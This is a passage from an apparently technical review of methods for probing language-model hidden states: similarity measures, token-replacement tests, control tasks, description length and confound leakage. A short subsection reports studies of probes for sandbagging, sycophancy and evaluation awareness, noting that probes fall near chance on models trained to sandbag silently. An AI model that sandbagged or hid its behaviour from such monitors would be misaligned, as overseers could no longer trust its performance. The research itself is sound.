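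Whitening gives a direction that contains only noise the same weight as any other, and it needs many more states than dimensions. Monet and LVR are based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose hidden states have 3,584 dimensions. Whitening the states of 100 inputs using only their own covariance would almost certainly give every pair a cosine of exactly −1/99, whatever the inputs were. The covariance has to come from a much larger sample, or the analysis has to keep only a few principal components.

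A trained projection can also separate states with almost any cosine similarity. Wind (2026) reports in *Prometheus Mind* that the states for "wife" and "brother" in a small language model had a cosine above 0.98, and that a trained projection reduced it to 0.09. This confirms that the two states differed, but the low value reflects the projection's training as much as the model.

Li and colleagues do not mention centring, standardising or whitening in their analysis. Zhang and colleagues standardised hidden states before training their probes, because otherwise the scale of the activations affected the scores. Xiao and colleagues applied centring and whitening to neighbouring latent tokens within one input. For comparison, they used meaningless placeholder tokens and ordinary text:

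| Cosine between neighbours | Latent tokens | Placeholders | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.888 | 0.992 | 0.482 |
| Centred | 0.817 | 0.998 | 0.521 |
| Whitened | 0.607 | 0.648 | 0.095 |

The shared mean explains little of this similarity. Even after whitening, neighbouring latent tokens are far more alike than neighbouring text tokens, and almost as alike as placeholders. This supports Li and colleagues' finding that successive latent tokens largely repeat one another. But a model could repeat a different vector for each question, so repetition within one input does not show that the tokens are independent of the input.

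### Comparing whole sets of states with CKA

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two sets of states for the same inputs, such as the first and the eighth latent token for each of n questions. Put the states of one set in the rows of a matrix X and those of the other in Y, and subtract the mean of each column. The linear version is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. One can get the same number by tabulating the inner products between all pairs of inputs, separately for each set, and taking the cosine between the two tables. A CKA of 1 means that both sets arrange the inputs in the same way, apart from the overall scale.

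CKA is unaffected by each set's mean, overall scale or rotation. The two sets can have different numbers of dimensions, so a researcher could compare latent tokens with vectors from a separate image model. For the tokens that Li and colleagues studied, CKA, unlike a raw cosine, could show whether the small differences between inputs at the eighth position follow the same pattern as those at the first.

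High-variance directions still dominate the result. In the earlier eight-state example, the slot that lost the answer would have a CKA of 0.994 with the slot that kept it.

CKA is also biased upwards when there are few inputs and many dimensions. If X and Y contain nothing but independent random numbers, with d dimensions each, the expected value is roughly

d / (n + d)

With 100 inputs and 3,584 dimensions, the similarity score is 0.97 even though the two sets of states are unrelated. The score is biased upward because each table of inner products includes every state's product with itself, which is always positive and often large.

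Real hidden states vary mainly along a few directions, which reduces the bias. A better estimate replaces d with the participation ratio, an effective number of dimensions computed from the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

On BLINK, Xiao and colleagues found a participation ratio of 2.6 for LVR's latent tokens and 54 for image vectors. With 100 inputs, two unrelated sets of vectors would have a CKA of about 0.03 if both had a participation ratio of 2.6, and about 0.35 if both had a ratio of 54. Debiased versions of CKA correct for this by leaving out each state's product with itself and adjusting the remaining sums. A simpler check is to shuffle the order of the inputs in one set, recompute CKA many times, and compare the real value with the shuffled values.

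### Replacing the latent tokens

Li and colleagues tested whether Monet uses its latent tokens by replacing all of them with the same vector, across all positions and questions. The table also gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model Monet was trained from.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Monet | Monet with one fixed vector | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V\* | 76.4% | 82.7% | 83.3% | +0.5 |
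| HR-Bench-4K | 68.0% | 71.1% | 70.1% | −1.0 |
| MME-RealWorld-Lite | 45.8% | 46.9% | 46.2% | −0.7 |

A fixed vector contains no information about the input, so this test doesn't depend on how the original tokens encoded that information. The 0.5-point gain on V\* is one question out of 191. Monet keeps its whole advantage over Qwen2.5-VL-7B on V\* with the fixed vector, so the advantage must come from other effects of training.

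The results on the other two benchmarks are less clear. The fixed vector removes about a third of Monet's 3.1-point advantage on HR-Bench-4K and nearly two thirds of its 1.1-point advantage on MME-RealWorld-Lite. These losses are small, but the latent tokens may still contribute a little. Accuracy can also stay the same while some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, so it would be useful to report the share of changed answers.

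Li and colleagues tried four replacements for Mirage's latent tokens on the route-planning puzzles. The fully trained model scored 77.0% with its own tokens, 77.2% with a fixed vector, 76.7% with added noise and 76.2% with noise alone. The noise had the same mean and standard deviation as the original tokens. With values close to zero, accuracy fell to 35.5% because the model began to repeat itself. Noise alone also contains no information about the puzzle, so this fall reflects disruption from an unusual input. The version of Mirage from the first training stage scored between 64.0% and 65.0% under all four replacements.

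Other studies have replaced LVR's tokens, which Li and colleagues did not do. Viveiros and colleagues tested six trained versions of four models, including LVR and Monet, on V\* and BLINK. In every case, at least one uninformative replacement kept accuracy within two points of the original. On BLINK, LVR's accuracy rose from 68% to 76% when zeros replaced its tokens. Across the five versions of LVR that Zhang and colleagues trained, no replacement or disturbance changed accuracy on V\* by more than about four points.

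Viveiros and colleagues attribute this to the training data. The target vectors mostly describe a part of the image that the model can already attend to, so it gains little from using them. When the researchers hid that part of the image and retrained LanteRn, accuracy was 75% with informative latent tokens and 59% to 61% with uninformative ones. Replacing the tokens can therefore reveal when a model depends on them.

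As an alternative, Li and colleagues trained a model called CapImagine to describe the intermediate images in words. Changing those words cut its accuracy on V\* from 85.9% to 22.5%, which they take as evidence that the words have a much stronger causal effect than latent tokens. The comparison is uneven because another language model had rewritten the words to lead to a wrong answer, whereas Monet's fixed vector did not favour any answer.

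A fairer comparison gives the model latent tokens from an image with a different answer. When Xiao and colleagues did this with LVR, the other image's answer became 5.8 percentage points more frequent. The same swap in ReaLVR made that answer 46.8 points more frequent. LVR's tokens seem to have a small effect that depends on their content.

### Answering from the latent tokens alone

In a third test, Li and colleagues collected Monet's latent tokens for questions from V\* and wrote 30 new multiple-choice questions about the same objects. If the original question was about an object's colour, for example, a new one might be about its shape. They then gave Monet the latent tokens and the new question without the image. Monet did worse than a model that guessed from the question text alone. With the image, Monet and a larger model each answered 23 of the 30 correctly, so the questions were answerable.

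This suggests that the tokens do not work as a general substitute for the image, but it is weaker evidence that they contain no visual information. Monet had generated them for a different question, so they might encode an object's colour but not its shape. Monet's training also always provided the original image, so it may be unable to answer without one. Finally, 30 questions give only a rough estimate. The result with the image has a 95% confidence interval from about 59% to 88%.

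Zhang and colleagues instead tested whether an LVR latent token encodes the answer to the original question, by training linear probes to predict the correct letter, A to D. Accuracy ranged from 32.5% to 41.9% across their five versions. They compare this with a chance level of 25%, but always choosing A would score 37% because the letters were not equally common. The probes therefore found little or no sign of the answer. There were only 191 questions for 2,048 dimensions, though, and the correct letter depends on the order of the options as well as on the image. A probe for the object's colour or position would be a better test of visual content.

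### Which conclusions depend on the cosines

The claim that latent tokens barely respond to the input is based on raw cosines between tokens from unrelated inputs. Changing one detail that determines the answer is a more informative test. Xiao and colleagues edited 2,048 images, for example by recolouring or removing an object. The correct answer changed for 81% to 86% of the images, depending on the type of edit, but LVR's answer changed for only 6% to 13%.

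The edits moved the average latent token by a cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) of 0.00016 to 0.00045. Two different BLINK questions from the same task are only 0.004 apart. For small angles, cosine distance grows with the square of the angle, so the edits turned the latent tokens by roughly a fifth to a third of the angle between two different questions. The comparison is rough because the images came from different collections, but it shows why a distance needs a baseline, since these would look negligible on their own. Finding out whether the tokens carry information about the edit would require training a probe to recover the new colour or shape.

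The cosines and the 30 derived questions are evidence that the tokens contain little visual information, but neither is conclusive. The claim that the answers hardly depend on the tokens' content is based on the replacements instead, so it would hold even if every latent token fully encoded its image.

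## Part-of-speech probes and random labels

Some of the probes described so far had far more dimensions than training examples. Aichberger and Hochreiter trained theirs on 256 questions, with 2,048 numbers per hidden state. A probe with that many dimensions can learn a lot from its labels alone, so its score depends on the probe as well as on the hidden states. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed training the same probe again on random labels as a check, and researchers still use this method.

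### A random tag for every word

Hewitt and Liang studied ELMo, an older language model that uses recurrent networks instead of attention. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from its hidden state, choosing among 45 tags such as singular noun or past-tense verb. The text came from the Penn Treebank, a collection of grammatically annotated English sentences.

The control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which the word keeps wherever it occurs. For example, "ran" has tag 10 in both "The cat ran quickly" and "The dog ran after", while "cat" has tag 37. The random tags are drawn with the same frequencies as the real part-of-speech tags.

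ELMo cannot have learned these tags during its own training, because they are random. But a probe can learn them, because each word keeps its tag. It has to recognise the word from the hidden state and memorise the tag that goes with it. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On ELMo's first layer, the results were as follows:

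| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to 10 directions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural network is only 0.1 points better than the linear probe on real tags, but 21.6 points better on random ones. It has over a million weights, compared with about 46,000 for the linear probe, and uses most of the extra capacity to memorise. Cutting its hidden units from 1,000 to 10 barely lowers accuracy on real tags. Dropout, a popular way to restrain networks by randomly switching off units during training, does not help. At a rate of 40%, it slightly lowers the large network's selectivity, to 4.1.

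Researchers still use this control. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applied it to part-of-speech tags in African languages, and in their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues describe it as a baseline for probes.

### How a probe succeeds without help

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post about the work, Hewitt points out that someone can train a network to recognise objects in a camera's images, but nobody would conclude that the camera had learned to recognise them. The network learns to do that from information in the images. Similarly, when a hidden state preserves the whole input, a probe can learn the task itself, so the probe's accuracy doesn't show that the model had learned it.

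Word identity is a confound when a probe predicts parts of speech. Pimentel and colleagues measured how much uncertainty about a word's tag remains when the word is given without the rest of the sentence. For English, the word alone reduced the uncertainty from 3.61 bits to 0.64, a reduction of 82%.

A probe with low selectivity could have relied on word identity, though it may not have, so its accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about the model.

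### ELMo's first and second layers

Earlier studies found that probes predict parts of speech slightly better from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang compared both layers with an untrained version, which passes ELMo's trained word vectors through a recurrent network with random weights. The table shows the linear probe's results.

| Hidden states | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
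|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| First layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

Accuracy on real tags fell by 0.6 points from the first layer to the second, while accuracy on random tags fell by 6.0. Words are evidently harder to identify in the second layer. The first layer's small advantage on real tags may come from easier access to word identity, in which case it would not be evidence that the first layer represents grammar better. Hewitt and Liang say that their result reopens the question of which layer does so but does not settle it.

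Probes on the second layer were also little more accurate than probes on the untrained network. With the large neural network as the probe, accuracy was slightly lower on the second layer, at 97.0% compared with 97.1%. But the second-layer probes had less access to word identity, so they must have relied more on something that ELMo learned.

These comparisons show that accuracy on random tags depends on the hidden states as well as the probe's capacity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this as an objection to the method, after finding that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the probes were applied to a random model. Hewitt and Liang found higher accuracy on random tags for the untrained network, which kept the trained word vectors. Selectivity is therefore safest for comparing probes on the same hidden states. A comparison between layers or models has to report accuracy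 on both the real and the random tags, since a change in either can change selectivity.

### Fitting 256 labels in 2,048 dimensions

Random labels can also show how little a perfect score on the training data means. Suppose there are p points in N dimensions, each labelled 0 or 1, which gives 2ᵖ possible labellings. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, considered how many of them a flat boundary through the origin can separate. The points must be in general position, which means that any N or fewer of them are linearly independent. Writing (n choose i) for the number of ways to pick i items out of n, the answer is

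C(p, N) = 2 × [(p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose N−1)]

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves this by adding one point at a time. Take a labelling of the first p points that some boundary separates. If a separating boundary can pass exactly through the new point, a slight tilt puts the point on either side, so the labelling can be extended in two ways. Otherwise, it can be extended in only one. Forcing the boundary through a given point removes one degree of freedom, so C(p, N−1) labellings can be extended in two ways. Therefore

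C(p+1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N−1)

and repeating this step gives the formula.

A linear probe usually has an offset, so its boundary need not pass through the origin. This is equivalent to adding a coordinate that always equals 1, so N is one more than the number of dimensions. For the four corners of a square, N is 3 and the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. The other two give opposite corners the same label and adjacent corners different labels, as in the earlier example where no straight line could separate equal pairs of numbers from unequal ones.

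When p is no larger than N, the sum in brackets includes every term up to (p−1 choose p−1) and equals 2ᵖ⁻¹, so C(p, N) = 2ᵖ. For 256 hidden states with 2,048 numbers each, N is 2,049, so a linear probe can fit all 2²⁵⁶ labellings perfectly, including labels assigned by coin toss. The probe can fit every labelling of up to 2,049 examples, and it can still fit exactly half of all labellings of 4,098 examples.

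Cover called the classification of a new point ambiguous if two boundaries both fit the training data perfectly but put the new point on opposite sides. Among the separable labellings, the share that leave a new point ambiguous is C(p, N−1) / C(p, N). With 256 examples, this is 2²⁵⁶ / 2²⁵⁶ = 1, so for any new question in general position, one probe that fits the training data perfectly predicts a correct answer and another predicts an incorrect one.

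Only accuracy on new inputs can show that a probe has found a regularity. If the labels were assigned by coin toss, the probe's expected accuracy on new inputs would be 50%, whichever boundary it had learned. The experimenter must also not use the test inputs to choose the layer or the probe's settings, because those choices would then be fitted to the test inputs.

If the hidden states are reduced to 20 principal components before training, a linear probe can fit fewer than one in 10⁴⁶ of the possible labellings of 256 points in general position. A perfect fit would then be very unlikely by chance, but PCA might already have discarded the direction that holds the property.

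### Simple or complex probes

Hewitt and Liang base their case for simple probes partly on the errors probes make. The large neural network probe often labelled singular names ending in "s", such as "Dataproducts", as plural proper nouns, while the linear probe did so much less often. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the larger probe detected signs of a plural and signs of a name separately and combined them itself. If so, that probe created a distinction the model may not make. A simple probe also gives evidence that information is in a form other parts of the model could easily use.

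Pimentel and colleagues disagree. They point out that the best solution to the control task is a lookup table with no learned parameters, so selecting for high selectivity means selecting probes that are bad at memorising. But knowing a language involves memorising a lot, most obviously words. They also interpret the example of the plural names differently. The more complex probes made fewer errors overall, so Pimentel and colleagues think these probes are less likely to mislead us about what the model encodes.

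A linear probe can also miss information. Hewitt and Liang's other task was to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. A subject, for example, depends on its verb. A bilinear probe, the equivalent of a linear probe for pairs of words, was right 89.0% of the time, and a neural network was right 92.3%. But the network scored 93.0% on the random version of the task, so its selectivity was −0.7. After Hewitt and Liang tuned the probes for selectivity, the best network reached 92.8%, compared with 91.0% for the bilinear probe, though the networks were not clearly better in every case. They accept that a more complex probe may be preferable for this task.

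The best available probe is suitable for testing whether hidden states contain information at all, but testing whether training has made that information usable requires a restricted probe.

### Measuring the effort with description length

Instead of restricting the probe, a researcher can measure how much effort it needs to reach its accuracy. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, do this by treating the probe as a way to compress labels. Alice has the hidden states and the labels, while Bob has only the hidden states. Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. In the online version of the code, they proceed as follows:

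1. Alice sends the first t₁ labels without compression, which takes log₂ K bits each if there are K classes.
2. Alice and Bob both train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Alice uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits.
4. They retrain the probe on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all n labels.

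If the blocks end at t₁, t₂, …, t_S = n, and θᵢ denotes the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels tᵢ+1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their hidden states)

where i runs from 1 to S−1. A probe that learns quickly gives a short code.

Suppose there are 800 labels of two kinds, in blocks that end at labels 100, 200, 400 and 800. The first block takes 100 bits to encode. If the probe assigns the correct labels probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 in the next three blocks, these take 32, 30 and 30 bits, for a total of 192. The labels take 319 bits with a probe that learns more slowly and assigns probabilities of 0.55, 0.7 and 0.95. Both probes reach 0.95 in the last block, but the second needs more examples to do so.

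Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo using a neural network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. Each cell gives the result for real tags, then the result for random tags.

| Hidden states | Accuracy | Codelength (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors, before the first layer | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 |
| First layer | 97.5% / 91.9% | 96 / 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3% / 89.4% | 115 / 717 |

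On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the codelength for the random tags was much longer. Comparing real and random tags by accuracy gave the wrong result in eight of ten probe settings, while comparing them by codelength gave the right result in all ten. The ranking of the two layers by codelength was also stable across random seeds, whereas changing the seed could reverse their ranking by accuracy.

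By this measure, parts of speech are easier to learn from ELMo's first layer than from its second. This is consistent with the selectivity results, because the code for random tags is also shorter in the first layer. Easier access to word identity could therefore explain part of the first layer's advantage.

### Comparing with an untrained model

A control task changes only the labels, whereas an untrained baseline changes only the hidden states, to show how much of a probe's success depends on what the model learned. Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above the word vectors with random matrices and ran the same probes on the trained and randomized versions, using a different collection of texts.

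For parts of speech, the probe's accuracy was 97.8% on the trained first layer and 95.7% on the random one. The codelengths were 192 and 294 kilobits, compared with 462 for the word vectors alone. Even random layers therefore help considerably, because they mix in information about neighbouring words. When the task was to label whole phrases, the trained layer needed 570 kilobits, the random layer 1,081 and the word vectors 1,149, so almost all the improvement came from training.

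Training did not always help. For deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing, an alternative code that transmits the probe's weights directly was slightly longer for the trained second layer (56.8 kilobits) than for the random one (54.3 kilobits).

The baseline determines what the comparison measures. Voita and Titov kept the trained word vectors in their baseline, so their comparison measured what the layers above those vectors had learned. For a model with slots, the natural baseline is the same model just before slot training, with the slot tokens already in place, because a fully random network would also lack everything the model had learned about language.

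### Probe accuracy and grammatical performance in 32 models

If a selective probe beats an untrained baseline, the model has learned something the probe can detect. The probe might still be a poor guide to how well the model handles grammar. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* on 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters, including versions of GPT-2, Llama, Pythia and T5.

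They trained three kinds of linear probe to recover a sentence's dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. One of them, the structural probe, learns a matrix B such that

|B(hᵢ − hⱼ)|² ≈ the number of links between words i and j

and its score is the share of the true links that it recovers. They trained the probes on the Penn Treebank and applied them to BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The sentences in a pair differ in one grammatical detail, as in "The guests who conceal every waiter donate" and the same sentence with "donates". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

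Across the 32 models, probe scores did not significantly predict BLiMP accuracy. The structural probe's scores accounted for about 5% of the variation (p = 0.12), and the other two probes' scores accounted for less. Probe scores were significantly related to accuracy on only one of 13 grammatical phenomena, agreement between pronouns like "herself" and the words they refer to, and only for two of the probes.

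Agarwal and colleagues are cautious about even that result because the scores of a control probe, which they trained to recover similarities in word meaning instead of grammar, significantly predicted accuracy on irregular word forms. A general difference in the quality of the hidden states could therefore make an unrelated probe look relevant.

They also looked at individual sentences from four difficult sets. In three of the sets, for most models, whether the structural probe found the crucial link matched whether the model got the pair right only 40% to 60% of the time, which is close to what chance would produce. If the probe and the model were each right 60% of the time, independently of each other, they would match in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of cases.

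These results are good evidence against using a probe's score as a substitute for testing a model's behaviour, but weaker evidence that the models do not use the information the probes recover. With one data point per model and overall BLiMP accuracies mostly between about 78% and 86%, the regression could easily miss a moderate relationship. All 32 models might also rely on syntactic information that the probes recover about equally well in each. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that their negative finding makes it unnecessary to ask about causation, but answering that question requires changing the hidden states of a given model.

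### A control task for slots

Hewitt and Liang's control needs an adjustment for slots, because a slot token is the same for every question. A random label for the token would be constant, and a separate random label for every question would leave nothing to learn that applies to new questions. The labels have to depend on some feature that recurs across questions, such as the first number, a person's name or the template from which the question was made. The control then works like this:

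1. Choose a recurring feature that the probe might use as a shortcut.
2. Give each value of the feature a random label, with the same label frequencies as in the real task.
3. For each slot, train the same kind of probe on the real labels and on the random ones, using the same training and test questions.
4. Repeat with new random labels, perhaps 20 times, and average the results.

The repetitions matter when the feature has few values. With 50 templates and two equally likely labels, the share of templates that get a particular label has a standard deviation of 7 percentage points.

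A probe can also memorise random labels too easily when they are assigned to a feature with few values. If the average states for the 50 templates are in general position, a linear probe with 2,048 dimensions can separate them under any labelling. It may then score almost perfectly on random labels, and selectivity will be low however well the slot encodes the real property. One solution is to use a feature with thousands of values, such as the numbers in the questions. Another is to hold out some templates for testing. Memorised labels don't help with new templates, so accuracy on the random labels should fall to chance, and any above-chance accuracy on the real property must come from something other than memorisation.

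Training a separate probe for each slot avoids another shortcut. With two classes, there are only 256 ways to label eight slots, and a probe trained on all the slots together could learn any of these labellings from the slot effect alone. Using the same random labels in every slot makes the control scores comparable. If the scores fall from the first slot to the last, the chosen feature has become harder to read, as word identity did between ELMo's layers.

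Researchers should repeat the whole procedure on the model as it was before slot training, and codelengths are worth reporting when accuracies are close to 100%. Even then, high selectivity does not rule out a confound in the real labels, such as question length, because assigning labels at random also breaks the link between the confound and the labels.

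## A perfect probe for types of reasoning

A probe can score perfectly by relying only on a confound that random labels cannot reveal. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on the language model Qwen3-14B to classify problems as deductive, inductive or abductive, and the probes were 100% accurate. When they removed information about the problems' source and format from the hidden states, accuracy fell to chance. They conclude that the probes had detected format and not reasoning. They may well be right, but the fall to chance is not evidence for this, because each type of reasoning came from a single benchmark and removing the source would also have removed any linear trace of the type.

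### One benchmark for each type

Deduction draws conclusions that must be true if the premises are, induction generalises from observed cases, and abduction looks for the best explanation of some observations. Sahoo and colleagues took 250 problems of each type:

| Type | Benchmark | Answer options | Qwen3-14B's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive | LogiQA 2.0 (logic questions about a passage) | 4 | 73.2% |
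| Inductive | ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 4 | 93.6% |
| Abductive | αNLI (choosing a hypothesis that explains two observations) | 2 | 91.2% |

They recorded the hidden state at the last token of each prompt and trained probes at every layer with five-fold cross-validation, which splits the problems into five parts and tests a probe on each part after training it on the other four. Accuracy was near chance in the early layers and reached 100% at layer 32 of 40. A UMAP projection of the hidden states at that layer showed three clean clusters.

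A second probe, which predicted the benchmark instead of the type of reasoning, also scored 100%. This was almost inevitable, because both probes used the same hidden states and the same labels under different names.

The number of answer options also partly reveals the label. Sahoo and colleagues report 33.3% accuracy for a classifier that uses only this number, but the figure looks like a mistake. Only αNLI problems have two options, so the classifier can get all 250 abductive problems right and half of the other 500, or 66.7%. The probe had other clues as well, since it was still nearly perfect on LogiQA and ARC alone, which both have four options. Those two benchmarks differ in vocabulary and subject matter, and perhaps in the reasoning they require.

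### Removing the confounds by regression

To remove the confounds, Sahoo and colleagues residualised the hidden states:

1. For each problem, list the confounds in a vector f. Theirs contained three indicators for the benchmark (1 for the problem's own benchmark and 0 for the others), the number of options and the length of the model's response.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts every coordinate of the hidden state from f. This gives a predicted state ĥ = Bf, where B holds the regression weights.
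3. Subtract the prediction to get the residual, r = h − ĥ.
4. Train a new probe on the residuals.

The new probe scored about 33.5%, where chance was 33.3%.

An invented example with two benchmarks shows what happens to a genuine signal. The first coordinate of each hidden state depends on format and the second on the type of reasoning. A regression that uses only the benchmark indicators predicts the average state for each benchmark.

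| Problem | Hidden state | Prediction | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA, first | (11, 1) | (10, 1) | (1, 0) |
| LogiQA, second | (9, 1) | (10, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| αNLI, first | (5, −1) | (4, −1) | (1, 0) |
| αNLI, second | (3, −1) | (4, −1) | (−1, 0) |

The second coordinate encoded the type of reasoning perfectly, but residualising set it to zero. The regression cannot separate differences between benchmarks from differences between types when the two always occur together.

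The same thing happens in any number of dimensions. Least-squares regression with an indicator for each benchmark makes the residuals average zero within each benchmark, whatever other confounds the regression includes. If every type has its own benchmark, the residuals also average zero within each type. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing concepts from hidden states, proves that linear predictors cannot beat a constant guess if and only if all classes have the same mean.

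One direction of the proof follows from Jensen's inequality. For a convex loss such as cross-entropy, a linear predictor's average loss on a class is at least its loss at the class mean. If all the class means are equal, the predictor gives the same output at each of them, so always guessing that output does at least as well as the predictor.

Sahoo and colleagues used ridge regression, which shrinks the weights slightly and so leaves a small part of the difference between the means. Apart from that remainder, their result follows from the design.

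Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023), in *Confound-leakage*, created this situation deliberately by using the label as the confound. On ten standard datasets, residualising made logistic regression less accurate, as the theorem predicts, but often made non-linear classifiers more accurate. On data about bank customers, a decision tree's AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.98. Residualising raised the AUROC from 0.48 to 0.99 even after Hamdan and colleagues had shuffled the data to remove any information about the label. The subtraction had shifted the values by tiny amounts that depended on the label, which the tree could use to predict it. A non-linear probe's score on residualised states is therefore hard to trust without the same shuffling test.

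### What the Qwen3 study leaves open

Sahoo and colleagues list as a limitation that the benchmark indicators may remove genuine signal. For future work, they suggest removing only the number of options and the response length. Yet in their abstract they attribute the separation entirely to format.

The milder test would also be inconclusive. The number of options still identifies every abductive problem. Response length is a doubtful confound because the model writes its response after computing the hidden state. If deductive problems make the model reason at greater length, removing length also removes part of the signal the probe is meant to detect.

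Their other two experiments are also inconclusive. In one, they compared the model's written reasoning with descriptions of the three types, and the closest description was the intended one in 42.5% of cases. Because chance is 33.3%, they concluded that the model uses a largely uniform strategy. With several hundred responses, though, 42.5% is about five standard errors above chance. The excess could reflect different ways of reasoning or just different topics.

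In the other experiment, they tried to steer the model from one type of reasoning to another by adding the difference between the two types' average hidden states. On problems the model had previously got wrong, steering produced correct answers 40.0% of the time, compared with 31.7% for random directions (p = 0.286). They used at most 15 problems, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

### Several sources and matched formats

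A better design would take problems of each reasoning type from several sources and test the probe on sources not used in training. Learning to recognise LogiQA would then not help the probe classify deductive problems from other sources.

Such tests can give very different results. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. With one pair of datasets, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B was 99.4% accurate on held-out requests from the same sources, but it recognised only 7.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a different collection.

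The number of sources limits how strong the evidence can be. With two sources for each of three types, there are 15 ways to group the six sources into pairs, so a permutation test that regroups whole sources cannot give a p-value below 1/15, or about 0.067. With three sources per type, there are 280 groupings, and the smallest possible p-value is 1/280, or about 0.004.

Residualising on source is safe only if every source supplies all three types. Adding sources that each supply one type does not help, because the source still determines the type. The three types could even use the same sentences: a rule (all the beans in this bag are white), a case (these beans are from the bag) and a result (these beans are white). Deduction infers the result from the other two, induction infers the rule, and abduction infers the case. If the problems also have the same number of options and the sentences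 appear in random order, most of the differences between the benchmarks disappear.

*Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) comes close to this for two of the types, since it builds abductive problems from syllogisms and compares them with deductive ones. Data made for all three types may not help. *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models* (2026) uses logical formulas for deduction, number sequences for induction and a third task for abduction, so a probe could again identify the type from the task alone.

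*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) studies whether Llama-3.1-8B distinguishes tests from ordinary use, varying the format of prompts independently of their purpose. A probe trained on benchmark questions and chat messages classified 94.5% of chat messages as tests once a language model had rewritten them in benchmark format. It also missed every test item that looked like conversation. After training on all four combinations of format and purpose, the probe misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten messages and recognised all the conversational test items. This training removes the format shortcut, but the probe may have learned to recognise ShareGPT, the one collection that supplied all the ordinary messages, rewritten or not.

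### Text that gives away the behaviour

Even within a single source, the prompt or the model's written reasoning may reveal the property the probe is meant to detect. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (ICML 2026) tested this for sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability), sycophancy and bias. Filtering out text that revealed the behaviour, such as system prompts or step-by-step reasoning, lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

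The same study also trained models to behave in these ways without putting the behaviour into words. On these models, the AUROC was 0.58 for bias and 0.51 for sandbagging, which is practically chance, compared with 0.74 and 0.89 in the unfiltered tests. The change of model may explain some of the gap, but the lower scores are consistent with the filtering results.

A probe can still detect information in the text when its score drops after filtering. In *The Illusion of Intent*, removing the most predictive words lowered the AUROC of probes for malicious requests from 1.0 to below 0.10. A score that far below chance means the probes almost always rank harmless requests above malicious ones, so they must still be responding to something in the text.

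A classifier that sees only the text gives a more direct comparison. Wang and Wei's team found that simple word-count classifiers were over 95% accurate on most pairs of datasets, while the probes exceeded 98%. Hidden states sometimes add more than this. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to predict which capabilities a request needs and tested them on 220 requests with misleading wording. The probes were 79% accurate, compared with about 62% for classifiers based on word sequences or sentence vectors.

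### Keeping the slots of one input together

Slots create a further problem because each input contributes several hidden states. Suppose each question has eight slots and an experimenter assigns the states to five folds at random. The chance that all seven other states from a test state's question are missing from the training data is (1/5)⁷, or one in 78,125. All eight states share the question's input effect, and if the label describes the question, they also share the label. The probe can then learn to predict the label from the question's input effect, which would raise its score even if every question had a random label.

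Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, corrects two errors of this kind in his earlier results. He had trained probes to tell which of two replies a person preferred. One probe used the difference between the replies' hidden states, and each pair of replies supplied both this difference and its negative. A linear probe that has learned one automatically gets the other right, and a random split could put one in the training set and the other in the test set. Accuracy was 84.5% with the random split, and 61.5% after he kept each pair on one side of the split and made some smaller corrections.

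The other probe judged one reply at a time. Most test replies had a partner in the training data that shared the same conversation but had the opposite label. The probe tended to assign the partner's label and scored 21.75%, far below chance. After correction, it scored 54.9%. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) similarly reports 24% accuracy when paired examples were split at random and 56% when they were split by pair.

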